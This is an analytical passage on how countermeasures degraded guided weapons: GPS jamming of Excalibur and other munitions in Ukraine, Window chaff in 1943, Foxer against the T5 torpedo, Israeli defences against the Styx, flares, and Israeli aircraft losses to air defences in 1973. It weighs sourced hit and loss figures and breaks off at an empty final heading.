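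The sample covers only M777s. Militarnyi's *The Russian Msta-S self-propelled howitzer hit with Excalibur* notes that Ukrainian crews also fired Excalibur from Polish Krab guns, and the Krab crews may have had different results.

Test shells also had easier targets. The testers at Yuma knew where the aim points were, but in Ukraine someone had to find the target, work out its coordinates and pass them to the gun before it moved. A mistake at any of these steps would count against the shell. Such mistakes, and Russian jamming that was already under way, could explain part of the gap between the 97% reliability at Yuma and the 55% hit rate in January 2023. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for the Sparrow missile, about 80% of the decline from 97% to 6% came after January, whereas 61% of the Sparrow's decline came before any enemy was involved. The comparison is loose, because reliability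 is not a hit rate, but Excalibur's record is much harder to blame on ordinary faults than the Sparrow's.

### Whether GPS jamming was the only cause

The Ukrainian assessment blamed Russian GPS jamming. The Economist thought it more likely that jammers had disrupted Excalibur's radar fuze, which measures the shell's height so that it can explode above the target. Either would be a countermeasure, but a better GPS receiver would not fix a jammed fuze. Crews can set Excalibur to explode on impact instead, which needs no radio signal. If the fuze had been the only problem, that setting would probably have restored much of the hit rate within weeks. The rate stayed low through the summer, which suggests that the guidance was impaired too.

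Other evidence points to causes besides GPS jamming. The Washington Post reports that guided 155 mm shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some not guided by GPS, and that the reason was unclear. Fuze jamming, a shortage of observation drones and more careful behaviour by Russian troops could each have affected shells with or without GPS guidance. Excalibur also needed time-consuming calculations and programming, and Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped firing it before the United States ended deliveries in late 2023.

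In July 2023, The Economist reported an unnamed Western official's claim that Excalibur was hitting its targets again. Ukrainian data put its hit rate that month at 7%. A repair may have worked briefly or in one place, but the Ukrainian data are stronger evidence than one official's remark because they cover thousands of recorded shots.

The Excalibur shell counts as a weapon defeated by countermeasures. Its hit rate from the same type of gun collapsed within months while Russian jamming increased, and no known change in the shells' reliability or the crews' training was large enough to explain the drop. It is less certain how much of the decline came from lost GPS, the fuze or impacts that nobody saw.

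### JDAM bombs and HIMARS rockets

Ukraine introduced the JDAM in February 2023, in an extended-range version whose wings let it glide up to 80 km. The first bombs surprised the Russians, but success rates fell within weeks. According to Ukrainian assessments, bombs in that period missed by 20 metres to 1.2 km. Jamming might have caused four of nine strikes to miss, according to leaked Pentagon documents.

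A JDAM on inertial navigation might be expected to miss by about 20 metres, but not by more than a kilometre. With the bias in the example above, a bomb would need about eight minutes to drift 1.2 km, which is longer than the glide should take. More likely, some bombs started with a wrong position. According to the Ukrainian documents, certain Russian jammers also disrupted the aircraft's navigation, and an aircraft with a wrong position will pass that error on to the bomb.

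The American repair fits this explanation because it ensured that each JDAM had a good GPS signal before leaving the aircraft, according to documents that The Economist cites. Improved guidance systems arrived in May 2023. Russia then added more jamming, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year. The JDAM seems to have remained more effective than Excalibur because it could start with a fresh position from the aircraft and carried a much larger warhead.

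The evidence on HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, is less consistent. Its main guided rocket, the GMLRS, became famous in 2022 for destroying Russian ammunition depots and command posts. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russian jamming later made HIMARS "completely ineffective". The newspaper also reports that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. The Ukrainian assessments did not cover these rockets, so there is no hit rate to show which account is right.

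Both descriptions could be true, but of different targets. A rocket with a warhead of about 90 kg can wreck an ammunition depot from 15 metres away, and its speed limits how long it has to drift. Another official pointed out that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water if it is off by 10 metres. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked for old, unguided M26 rockets, because jamming could not affect them and their many bomblets would cover a wide area.

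### One bomb launched two ways

Ukraine used the GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb, a 250-pound GPS-guided glide bomb, in two forms. Nearly 90% of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets, according to Ukrainian assessments. The Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB), which puts the same bomb on a rocket, did so badly that Ukraine stopped using it.

The documents attribute the aircraft version's success to its small surface area, which made it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept. That would help it get past air defences but wouldn't protect its receiver from jamming. The ground-launched version carries the same bomb, so small size cannot explain why only the aircraft version worked.

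The launch method probably matters more. An aircraft can give the bomb its position just before release. A ground-launched bomb must withstand the rocket's acceleration and usually flies farther, so it has more time to drift if it loses GPS. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 2024 that an adapted weapon had failed "for multiple reasons", including jamming and tactical and logistical problems. He did not name it, but experts told The Washington Post that he meant the GLSDB.

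Russian jamming was probably not the only reason the GLSDB failed, since later upgrades suggest that some of the trouble was mechanical. In early 2025 the Americans test-fired 19 upgraded GLSDBs, and the upgrade included stronger internal connections, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*. Stronger connections may help a weapon survive launch, but they do little against jamming.

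The 90% figure for the aircraft version also needs some caution, because Ukraine received its first GBU-39s only in November 2023 and the assessments ended in April 2024. JDAM and Excalibur had also seemed effective early on, and Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

### Repairs, and the weapons in 2025 and 2026

Some of the most useful responses to jamming required no new weapon. Ukrainian forces used drones to hit known jammers before firing HIMARS, sometimes successfully. A powerful jammer is easy to find because it has to transmit, and Russia pulled many of its best ones back from the front, leaving gaps in coverage. By mid-2023 the United States was sending Ukraine maps of jamming activity 32 times a day. Crews could also change when and where they fired. Russian jammers sometimes interfered with Russia's own radios and satellite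 navigation, which gave Russian commanders a reason to switch them off at times.

Another fix is to rely less on GPS. Ukrainian officials considered Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile less vulnerable to jamming because it has two other navigation systems, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Such systems cost more than a GPS receiver, and Russian air defences still shot down some of the missiles.

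Newer receivers are arriving slowly. DOT&E reported in 2014, the year Excalibur 1b passed its test, that receivers for M-code, the modernised military signal, were still prototypes. L3Harris (2026), an American manufacturer, announced in March that it had delivered its 100,000th M-code receiver. According to HigherGov's *Precision Artillery Munitions*, the US Army was still working to put M-code into Excalibur under its 2026 budget. That budget planned a contract for more shells in April 2026, with the first deliveries a year later, and still described Excalibur as resistant to jamming.

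The table gives the best available results for each weapon and its latest known position.

| Weapon | Results in Ukraine | Main repair | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur | 55% of shells hit at best in early 2023, 6% in August | M-code receiver, still in progress | Ukraine gave it up in 2023; the US Army planned to buy more |
| JDAM, extended range | misses of 20 m to 1.2 km in early 2023; over 60% hit for much of the year | good GPS signal before release; improved guidance | US purchases of JDAM kits continue |
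| GMLRS rocket | misses of 15 m or more under jamming; no hit rate | attacks on jammers; extra positioning equipment | deliveries to Ukraine resumed in July 2025 |
| GBU-39, from aircraft | nearly 90% hit up to April 2024 | none reported | US purchases continue |
| GLSDB | poor from first contact | upgrade against jamming; stronger internal connections | shipments due to resume in March 2025 |

The dates for the last two deliveries come from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US resumes partial supply of weapons to Ukraine* (2025) (GMLRS) and Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) (GLSDB). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* lists 1,500 JDAM kits for the 2026 fiscal year and a request for 1,150 more in 2027.

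Continued purchases are weak evidence that the repairs work. In August 2023, when Ukraine's confirmed hit rate for Excalibur was 6%, the US Army ordered another $276.5 million worth of the shells (Hoffman, 2023, *Raytheon Awarded $276M to Supply Army GPS-Guided Artillery Shells*). The Army may have wanted them for wars in which American aircraft would destroy the jammers first, or to refill its stocks. Hit rates from 2025 or 2026 under known jamming would be better evidence, but the Ukrainian assessments that reached the press stop in April 2024.

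Russian weapons that use satellite navigation have the same weakness. After Russia launched more than 40 missiles on 13 January 2024, Ukraine's air force said that over 20 had failed to reach their targets and that electronic warfare had diverted at least some of them. An executive at a Ukrainian jammer company, who has an interest in the technology, told The Kyiv Independent that Pokrova, a national system that sends false navigation signals, had made the missiles it spoofed 40% less accurate. Russia responded by firing more ballistic missiles.

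## Chaff, flares and torpedo decoys

A homing weapon follows its target with a sensor called a seeker, which may measure only the strength and direction of a radar echo, an underwater noise or a source of heat. Anything that produces a strong enough signal of the same kind will attract the weapon, even a strip of foil or a pair of clanking pipes.

Sound and heat weaken with the square of the distance. A seeker that turns toward the stronger of two sources will therefore choose the decoy whenever

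D / d² > T / t²

where D and T are the power that the decoy and the target give off, and d and t are their distances from the seeker. If the decoy is a hundred times as powerful, the seeker will prefer it until the target is ten times closer. Engineers can make a seeker check something else as well, such as how quickly a heat source brightens. They then have to guess how future decoys will differ from real targets, and drones that recognise targets from images have a version of the same problem.

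### Window and the German night fighters

In the summer of 1943, German night fighters relied on radar at two stages of an interception. Under a system called Himmelbett, the Luftwaffe divided the approaches to Germany into boxes. A ground controller used radar to steer a fighter close to a bomber passing through his box. The fighter's crew then made the final approach with their own small radar, called Lichtenstein.

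The British cut each foil strip of Window, their name for chaff, to about half the radar's wavelength. A strip of that length resonates with the radar's signal and returns a much stronger echo than its size would suggest. Würzburg, the main ground radar, worked at a wavelength of about 53 cm and Lichtenstein at about 61 cm, so half a wavelength was between 27 and 31 cm. The strips measured 30 cm by 1.5 cm, according to The National Interest's *This Crushed Hitler*.

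The British learned from a flight in December 1942 that one length of strip could work against both radars. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War* describes how a Wellington bomber left the other aircraft on a raid and posed as a straggler. When a night fighter attacked, the crew measured its radar signals and radioed the details home. They then flew the badly damaged aircraft back towards England and ditched it in the Channel.

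According to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, tests had shown by early 1943 that Window, the British chaff, would work, but the British government feared that Germany would copy it and blind British radar. The government did not allow its use until July. Germany had developed similar strips, called Düppel, and by the usual account kept them secret for the same reason. The RAF lost aircraft because of the delay, although earlier use would have let the Germans start on a remedy sooner.

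On the first raid with Window, against Hamburg on the night of 24 July, the RAF lost 12 of around 790 bombers, according to The War Zone's *Horror Of ‘Firestorm’ Introduced By Europe’s Deadliest Bombing Raid 80 Years Ago*. That is 1.5%. Over four raids on the city it lost 87 aircraft, or 2.8%, compared with a usual 6% there. At the old rate the same number of flights would have cost about 186 aircraft, so Window may have saved about 100. But its advantage was already shrinking. The first three raids cost 57 aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*, so the fourth alone cost 30, or about 4% of the force. (A thunderstorm probably contributed to that.)

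Figures from Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, show how the Germans recovered. The site prints the second rate as 29%, evidently a misprint for 2.9%.

| Period | Main German method | Bombers lost on major raids |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April to 25 July 1943 | radar-directed boxes | 4.9% |
| 24 July to 16 August 1943 | confusion after Window | 2.9% |
| 17 August to 31 December 1943 | Wild Boar | 4.6% |
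| 1 January to 31 March 1944 | Tame Boar | 5.5% |

The Germans recovered quickly partly because they were already testing a replacement. Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, wanted to send single-engined fighters without radar to the city under attack, where their pilots could see the bombers against the fires and searchlights. Josef Kammhuber, who had built up the box system, opposed the idea. Herrmann went over his head to General Weise, and Weapons and Warfare says Weise allowed a trial. Herrmann shot down his first bomber this way on the night of 3 July, three weeks before the British first used Window.

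After Hamburg, the Luftwaffe's whole night-fighter force used this method, called Wild Boar. The RAF lost 58 bombers in a raid on Berlin in late August, then 7.6% and 6.3% of the aircraft it sent on the next two raids there, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*. Around the turn of the year, the Luftwaffe turned to Tame Boar, in which fighters attacked the bomber stream along its route. Their new SN-2 radar had a wavelength of more than three metres, so foil cut for the older radars reflected little of its signal.

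Window still hid individual bombers, and stragglers outside the foil suffered most. But the German fighters no longer had to follow one bomber at a time and only needed to find the stream or guess its target. Window helped the RAF when they guessed wrong. On 29 September, it hid the bombers' turn toward Bochum while German controllers sent their fighters to Bremen, 120 miles away. The RAF lost only 2.6% of its 352 bombers.

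The evidence that Window worked is strong. The RAF could count its own missing aircraft accurately, and losses fell too abruptly in July for gradual changes to explain. The later rise in losses is harder to attribute, because raids on Berlin kept the bombers over Germany for longer. The size of a raid mattered too. In early October, small forces of Lancasters on short raids lost between 0.8% and 2.7% of their aircraft, while forces of 500 or more lost about 5%.

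Some German veterans believed that Window had helped their side in the long run, because the new tactics used every fighter crew, not just the experienced ones who had claimed priority in the boxes. The 5.5% loss rate in early 1944 fits that view, but attacks on distant, heavily defended targets could also explain it.

### The T5 torpedo and the towed noise-maker

In September 1943 German submarines began firing the T5, a torpedo that homed on propeller noise, at the warships escorting Allied convoys. Escorts were poor targets for ordinary torpedoes because they were small and fast and often headed straight for the submarine, but their speed made them easier for the T5 to hit. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis of the campaign, estimates that a homing torpedo could detect a ship moving at 15 knots from about five times as far away as the same ship moving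 at 7 knots.

The submarine's crew fired the T5 on a course to meet the target. The torpedo had two underwater microphones in its nose, one pointing 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right. When the noise on one side was 2 or 3 decibels louder, the rudder swung hard that way and stayed there until the other side became louder. The torpedo therefore weaved toward the ship, at up to 24.5 knots. If the crew had set it for a shot from ahead and it missed, it circled until its microphones picked up the ship again.

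The Allies had unusually good warning of the German acoustic torpedo, and by early 1943 they knew from intelligence that it was in production. They had homing torpedoes of their own, and according to WW2DB, the American research organisation behind one of them developed a countermeasure to it at the same time. They also had a suitable noise-maker, designed to set off acoustic mines. It consisted of two parallel steel bars that knocked together as water flowed between them.

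Foxer, the British version for escorts, had two noise-makers towed about 200 yards behind the ship and 100 yards apart. Each was about 20 decibels louder than a ship, or a hundred times the sound power. By the formula above, a torpedo directly between the ship and one noise-maker would have to come within about 18 yards of the ship before the ship sounded louder.

That calculation assumes that the torpedo detects sound equally well in every direction. The British suspected that it might barely detect sounds behind it. If so, it could run over a single noise-maker and then home on the ship ahead. With two side by side, it would still be able to detect the other after running over the first. The Americans decided that one noise-maker was enough and easier to handle.

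In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T5 torpedoes aboard. Measurements showed that the T5 was much less sensitive to sound from behind than the Americans had expected, which made relying on a single noise-maker seem riskier. But when they ran the captured torpedoes that October, a single noise-maker protected the ship well, although one torpedo fired from almost straight ahead still hit. The knocking of the noise-maker's pipes upset the T5's receiver and made the torpedo swerve so widely that it never passed directly over the noise-maker. The designers had not planned this effect, and engineers fully explained it only after the war.

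Foxer made an escort safer from the T5 but worse at hunting the submarine. It limited the ship's speed and turning, interfered with its sonar and gave the submarine early warning of the ship's approach. The gear was also hard to put in the water and wore out quickly.

By the end of the war Allied analysts had counted 51 probable T5 hits, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships. Of those 32 ships, seven were towing a noise-maker and 22 were probably using no countermeasure. These numbers suggest that noise-makers helped, but they don't account for how much time ships spent with and without one, or how many torpedoes missed.

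Countermeasures probably made the T5 less effective, but Excalibur in Ukraine is a stronger example of a weapon they defeated. The Allies had Foxer almost from the start, so there is little early combat performance to compare with, and many of the torpedoes were probably duds. Some of Foxer's effect may also be missing from the records, because German crews reportedly had orders not to fire a T5 near a noise-maker unless they were almost directly behind the target. Those orders would have prevented many shots.

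### German claims and the slow response

The T5's first large test was an attack on two Atlantic convoys between 20 and 22 September 1943. The Germans claimed to have sunk 12 escorts and nine merchant ships, but the Allies had lost three escorts, at least two of them to T5s, and six merchant ships.

The crews had little chance of knowing whether a T5 had hit. After firing one, a submarine had to dive deep, so its crew judged the result by sound, and Uboataces says that they often mistook premature explosions for hits. A torpedo set off by a decoy would also have sounded much like a hit. In one attack, the noise-maker behind the Canadian destroyer *Saskatchewan* set off a torpedo and a column of water rose 100 feet, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Allied Surface Operations*.

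Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy, did not begin to doubt the T5 until the spring of 1944, about six months after its first success. Over-claiming hits can delay a repair because commanders see no need for one, and it makes the fault harder to find because nobody investigates a miss recorded as a hit.

The Germans reacted much faster to Window. Their radar operators saw false echoes on the first night, and within weeks the whole night-fighter force had changed its tactics. Being able to see the failure probably helped them react quickly, but the Wild Boar tactics also needed little new equipment, whereas a torpedo that could ignore Foxer needed a new homing system. German engineers did eventually design a torpedo, the T11, that NavWeaps describes as less influenced by Foxer.

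### The Styx missile in 1973

Egyptian boats fired four Soviet-made Styx anti-ship missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967 and hit with three. India fired nine against Pakistan in 1971 and hit with eight. In October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian missile boats fired about 50 at Israeli vessels and hit none. These totals come from the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975).

The early record makes the missile look better than it was. The crews of the *Eilat* and the Pakistani warships were taken by surprise and did nothing to stop the missiles, according to Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*. The eight Indian hits also included targets on shore, such as an oil tank, and Schulte names only four ships among them. There had even been a hint that the Styx might struggle against small vessels. Egypt fired four at an Israeli fishing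 boat, the *Orit*, and none hit it, although a near miss sank it. (Schulte dates this to 1970 and Weapons and Warfare to May 1968.)

After losing the *Eilat*, Israel sped up its purchase of small, fast missile boats. The boats' Gabriel missile had about half the range of the Styx, so they would spend 20 to 30 minutes within the enemy's range before they could fire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Navy*. The navy's chief electronics officer, Herut Tsemach, had no Styx to examine and had to guess what electronics a Soviet engineer would have put in it. He proposed jammers to drown out or deceive the missile's radar, with chaff as a backup. Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats out of France and Transformed Naval Warfare* (2020) notes that only combat could show whether he had guessed correctly.

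The CIA describes the boats' other defences and how their crews used them:

1. A receiver picked up the enemy's search radar, so the crew knew when the enemy had probably detected them.
2. The boat's own radar tracked the incoming missile.
3. When the missile was 10 to 15 km away, rockets spread chaff across its path and the boat headed straight for it at full speed. A boat seen from the front reflects less radar energy, and an absorbent coating on the forward superstructure reduced the echo further.
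4. A short-range launcher put more chaff off to one side, to draw the missile away.
5. Gunners fired at any missile that kept coming.

The chaff needed to work only briefly, because a Styx missile that turned toward it might not have time to find the boat again.

The Egyptians and Syrians made these tactics easier. They left their radars on, talked freely by radio, and typically fired at a maximum range of about 24 nautical miles before fleeing for harbour. The missile flew at roughly 300 metres per second, so the Israelis had about two and a half minutes to respond. Firing from 15 miles would have cut that to about a minute and a half and still kept the Arab crews outside the Gabriel's 12-mile range. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the Israelis planned to let the enemy fire at maximum range and deceive the missiles as they arrived.

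Schulte's count of the war's missiles is slightly lower than the CIA's. The table leaves out four Gabriel hits on merchant ships.

| Engagement | Styx fired | Styx hits | Gabriels fired | Gabriel hits on warships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latakia, 6 October | 8 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Baltim, 8 October | 16 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Latakia, 10 October | 12 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Tartus, 11 October | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Other clashes | 8 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
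| **Total** | **47** | **0** | **50** | **19** |

Bad luck cannot explain these results, because if each missile had an independent chance of hitting, 47 straight misses would be unlikely unless that chance was below about 6%. The targets' defenses alone do not seem to explain them either. Schulte counts 121 missiles fired at defended ships up to 1992, of which 26% hit. Excluding the 47 Styx missiles, 43% hit.

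It is less clear which Israeli measure was most effective. The boats' small size and agility must have helped, but they cannot explain every miss, because four missiles aimed at tank landing ships also missed. Gunfire brought down three missiles, although many of the officers involved thought the electronic measures had already diverted them or would have. The crews used several defences at once, so the hit rate does not show how much chaff, jamming or manoeuvre each contributed.

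In the last two battles, the Syrians also used decoys: their boats sheltered behind merchant ships and came out only to fire. The four Gabriels that hit merchant ships did so in these battles, so the tactic gave the Syrian boats some protection, but it didn't make the Styx more accurate.

Chaff can also endanger nearby ships, because it diverts a missile without destroying it. According to Schulte, the British frigate *Ambuscade* used chaff to divert two Argentine Exocet missiles during the Falklands War in 1982. The missiles then locked onto the transport ship *Atlantic Conveyor* and hit it. Twelve sailors died and the ship later sank.

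### Flares against heat-seeking missiles

The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974) describes US Air Force tests in 1970 and 1971 of flares against seekers from its own Falcon missile and the Soviet Atoll. A Phantom carried the seekers one or five miles behind a B-52 bomber without launching them. The B-52 dropped one, two or three flares, then turned 40 degrees and climbed 500 feet. The seeker followed the flares in every valid trial but one, in which the B-52 dropped a single flare that burned less brightly than usual.

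However, the bomber's engines were running fairly cool, which made the missiles easier to decoy. The flares were about ten times as bright as the B-52 at the wavelengths the Atoll detected, and four times as bright at those the Falcon detected. With an exhaust temperature of 500°C, one of the two B-52 models would have been about two and a half times as bright in the Atoll's band. The flares would then have been roughly four times as bright as the aircraft, which would probably still have been enough. In separate trials with a Phantom as the target, a decoy had to be more than twice as bright as the aircraft to work reliably. Even a much brighter decoy often failed if the seeker did not have to turn to follow the aircraft, so the B-52's turn may also have helped the flares work.

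Missile designers responded with seekers meant to reject flares. A flare usually burns hotter than a jet exhaust, so it gives off a different mix of infrared wavelengths. It also brightens suddenly and quickly falls behind the aircraft. A seeker can check for these differences, but engineers have to set its thresholds for them using whatever flares they can obtain.

John Manclark, who commanded a secret US Air Force squadron that flew Soviet-built fighters, gave the best-known example of such a seeker failing. He recalled that in 1987 the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder missile, ignored American flares but followed Soviet ones, which were dirtier and varied more. His story is plausible and he was well placed to know, but it is one officer's recollection and doesn't include the number of trials or misses.

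A more recent case is weaker evidence. On 18 June 2017, Michael Tremel, a US Navy pilot, fired an AIM-9X, a much newer Sidewinder, at a Syrian Su-22 and missed, then shot the aircraft down with a radar-guided missile. Tremel said that he lost sight of the Sidewinder's smoke trail and did not know what had happened to it. Many articles say that the Su-22's flares decoyed the missile, but a faulty missile could have looked the same from his cockpit.

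## Israeli aircraft against Egyptian and Syrian air defences in 1973

In the 1973 war, the Israeli air force had no working jammer for the SA-6, a Soviet surface-to-air missile carried on tracked vehicles. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, and some observers concluded that aircraft could no longer support troops against modern defences. In 1975, however, the CIA found that Egypt and Syria had shot down Israeli aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967, and that their defences had protected the Arab armies mainly by disrupting Israeli attacks.

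### What Israel expected after 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Egyptian and Syrian air forces, largely on the ground, and then attacked Arab troops who had little protection. Afterwards, Israel relied on aircraft for much of the work that other armies gave to artillery. Brant (1986), in *Battlefield Air Interdiction in the 1973 Middle East War*, puts the air force's share of the defence budget at more than half.

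The Israeli air force learned about Soviet missiles in the War of Attrition, a series of raids and bombardments along the Suez Canal that ended with a ceasefire in August 1970. It bombed SA-2 sites repeatedly, and one eight-hour raid destroyed every battery along much of the canal. Then new Soviet missiles, radars and electronics made Israeli tactics ineffective, and Egypt shot down nine Phantoms in the last days before the ceasefire. Egypt built 45 missile sites in the ceasefire zone within a month.

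In 1971 an Israeli air force spokesman said, "We are convinced we have the full answer to missiles," and predicted that Israel would overcome the whole system in two or three days. The claim had some basis, since the CIA judged that by 1973 Israeli jammers and tactics had left the SA-2 little threat. But the spokesman made his prediction before Egypt and Syria received their 25 SA-6 battalions in 1972 and 1973.

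### Missiles and guns at every height

Egypt defended the canal with about 30 SA-2, 20 SA-3 and 10 SA-6 units and more than 2,000 guns. Syria had 11 SA-2, 11 SA-3 and 15 SA-6 battalions and 1,900 guns. Soldiers on both fronts also carried the shoulder-fired SA-7. These weapons covered different heights, and their ranges overlapped.

| Weapon | Heights it mainly covered | What an Israeli pilot could do |
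|---|---|---|
| SA-2 | high, to above 60,000 feet | jam its radar, or evade |
| SA-3 | somewhat lower | jam its radar, or evade |
| SA-6 | medium and low | drop chaff if the aircraft carried it, or dive away |
| SA-7 | very low | fly fast or stay higher |
| ZSU-23-4 gun | within about 2.5 km | stay higher |

Avoiding one weapon often brought an aircraft within range of another. Pilots who flew low to escape the SA-2 and SA-3 faced SA-7s and the ZSU-23-4, a tracked vehicle with four radar-aimed 23 mm cannon. According to Meyer, in *Missiles and Aircraft (Part 3)*, pilots escaped the SA-6 with a steep dive that also took them into range of the guns.

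Attacking an SA-6 launcher carried the same risk. In the next part of the series, Meyer describes pilots diving almost vertically onto launchers to exploit the missile's shallow path just after launch. They could not pull out before coming within range of the guns.

The SA-7, which homed on an aircraft's hot tail and carried a small warhead, did less harm. According to *The Yom Kippur War* (Doyle, 2016), a thesis that draws on declassified Pentagon reports, it damaged 26 Skyhawks (light American-built attack aircraft) that still got home. The Israelis then lengthened the Skyhawk's tailpipe so that missiles would hit farther from the engine.

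### Why the jammers failed against the SA-6

The SA-2 took its steering commands from the ground, so jamming its radar's frequencies could spoil its aim. The SA-6 used semi-active homing, like the Sparrow, but its radar was on the ground instead of in an aircraft.

Jammers built for the older missiles therefore did not stop the SA-6. They transmitted on the wrong frequencies and were designed to confuse a ground radar, whereas the SA-6 missile also had its own receiver. Brant adds that SA-6 crews could change their radar frequencies and move their launchers. The CIA noted that the defences as a whole used so many frequency bands that no fighter could carry jammers for all of them.

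Some American jamming pods had an experimental setting meant to distract the SA-6's receiver. Doyle reports that the Israelis left it off because they feared the missile would home on the jamming. The fear was reasonable, since a jammer may give a receiver that follows radio waves a stronger signal to track, but it left the setting untested in combat.

The Pentagon told Congress in December 1974 that the Israeli air force had not trained its crews to use its American jamming equipment. Before the war, the whole Skyhawk fleet had only 30 radar warning receivers, and the A-4H, the version Israel lost most often, had no chaff dispenser.

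Israeli pilots reported that SA-6s had followed chaff instead of their aircraft, so chaff was already a partial defence, but many crews may have lacked it. The A-4H's losses are weak evidence for this, because it may also have flown the most. The SA-6 was a new threat, but Israeli shortages and lack of practice probably made it more dangerous. But the Arab armies lacked the long-range search radar that normally supported the SA-6, and a complete system might have given Israeli pilots even more trouble.

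### The failed raid of 7 October

Israel had planned to destroy the missiles before using its aircraft to support troops, under plans called Tagar for the Egyptian front and Dugman for the Syrian front. But on the morning of 6 October, Prime Minister Golda Meir ruled out a first strike, partly to keep American support. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, before Israel had mobilised its reserves. On the Golan Heights, about 180 Israeli tanks faced some 950 Syrian ones.

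The air force began Tagar the next day but completed only the first phase, against airfields and guns. Commanders then sent the aircraft north to help the troops on the Golan, which left the Egyptian missile sites untouched.

Those troops had already seen how dangerous air support had become. At dawn an Israeli commander, Oded Erez, had asked for air strikes. Syrian missiles shot down all four Skyhawks in the first flight and two of the four in the second, and he made no further requests.

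When the air force attacked the Syrian batteries later that day, it had no up-to-date positions for the mobile SA-6s. Its jamming helicopters had gone to the Egyptian front and could not return in time, and urgent calls from the army kept drawing aircraft away. Military Wiki's *Operation Model 5*, a weak source, says that the batteries had already moved and that guns hit most of the damaged aircraft because they were flying so low.

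The raid destroyed one battery, and Israel lost six Phantoms. Two airmen died and Syria captured nine. Doyle says that another ten Phantoms came back heavily damaged, but the Pentagon table he reproduces lists only two with major damage for the whole day.

Binyamin Peled, who commanded the air force, told the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, that it had been forced to do everything "in reverse order". Many senior Israeli officers later thought that abandoning Tagar was the worst mistake of the war. The failure over Syria is only a weak reason to doubt them. Only about a sixth of the missile units along the canal were SA-6s, and the older missiles were much harder to move, so the Israelis would have had better information about their positions. The jamming helicopters were also on the canal front. But finishing Tagar would have left the troops on the Golan with less help on a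 day when they badly needed it.

### How many aircraft Israel lost

The table gives losses per 100 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The rows for the Golan, Phantoms and Skyhawks use Pentagon counts that Doyle reports, and the other rows use CIA counts.

| Aircraft or front | Period | Lost | Sorties | Lost per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantoms | 7 October | 7 | 187 | 3.7 |
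| Skyhawks | 7 October | 10 | 278 | 3.6 |
| Phantoms and Skyhawks | 15–19 October | 11 | 1,837 | 0.6 |
| Golan Heights | to the end of 7 October | 14 | 272 (strikes only) | 5.1 |
| Egyptian front | 6–9 October | 32 | 1,897 | 1.7 |
| Egyptian front | 10–24 October | 19 | about 6,500 | 0.29 |
| Egyptian front | whole war | 51 | about 8,400 | 0.61 |
| Syrian front | whole war | 51 | about 2,800 | 1.8 |

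The totals for each front are estimates. The CIA knew how Israel had divided its ground-attack sorties between Egypt and Syria, and assumed the same division for air patrols. Patrols generally kept away from the missiles, so the rates that include them understate the risk of attacking a defended target. In the first eight days over Syria, Israel lost 37 aircraft in about 1,500 strike sorties, or 2.4 per 100. (The CIA's figure of 2.8 also counts six Mirage fighters that Israel lost on other missions.)

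On 7 October, 17 Phantoms and Skyhawks were shot down and another 42 came back damaged, so about one sortie in eight ended with a lost or damaged aircraft. Israel had 85 Phantoms that day and lost 8% of them. At that rate, half the Phantoms would have been gone in about eight days.

But the raid on the Syrian batteries accounted for six of the seven Phantoms lost, and the two flights that Erez called in accounted for six of the ten Skyhawks. The day's average loss rate therefore overstates the danger of most sorties and greatly understates the danger of flying at an intact group of missile batteries.

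A Pentagon team that visited Israel just after the war collected these figures on the causes of Phantom and Skyhawk losses.

| Cause | Phantoms | Skyhawks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-to-air missiles | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Guns | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Missiles and guns together | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Enemy aircraft | 3 | no data | 3 |
| Unknown | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Total** | **32** | **53** | **85** |

Missiles played a part in at least 43 of the 85 losses, or 51%. The CIA's count of all aircraft, combat and non-combat, gives similar proportions. It attributes 40 of 109 losses to the SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 together, four to the SA-7, 31 to guns, and six to missiles and guns combined.

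Neither count includes a figure for aircraft shot down by the SA-6. Meyer repeats an analyst's estimate that the ZSU-23-4 caused 43% of combat losses and the SA-6 29%. The two official counts are probably better evidence, and both attribute more losses to missiles than to guns. The Pentagon's count has 18 losses of unknown cause, however, and if guns caused all of them, guns shot down slightly more aircraft than missiles did. Guns also depended on missiles to force aircraft down into their range, so a table of causes cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

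Early reports exaggerated the SA-6's success. Army Aviation Magazine's *Arab ace in the recent 20 day war* called it the most potent weapon in the Arab defences and cited a Dutch UN observer who credited it with shooting down 30 aircraft in one day over Syria. Official counts contradict that claim. Israel lost 14 aircraft on that front by the end of 7 October and 29 more over the next six days, for a total of 43.

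### The CIA's reassessment

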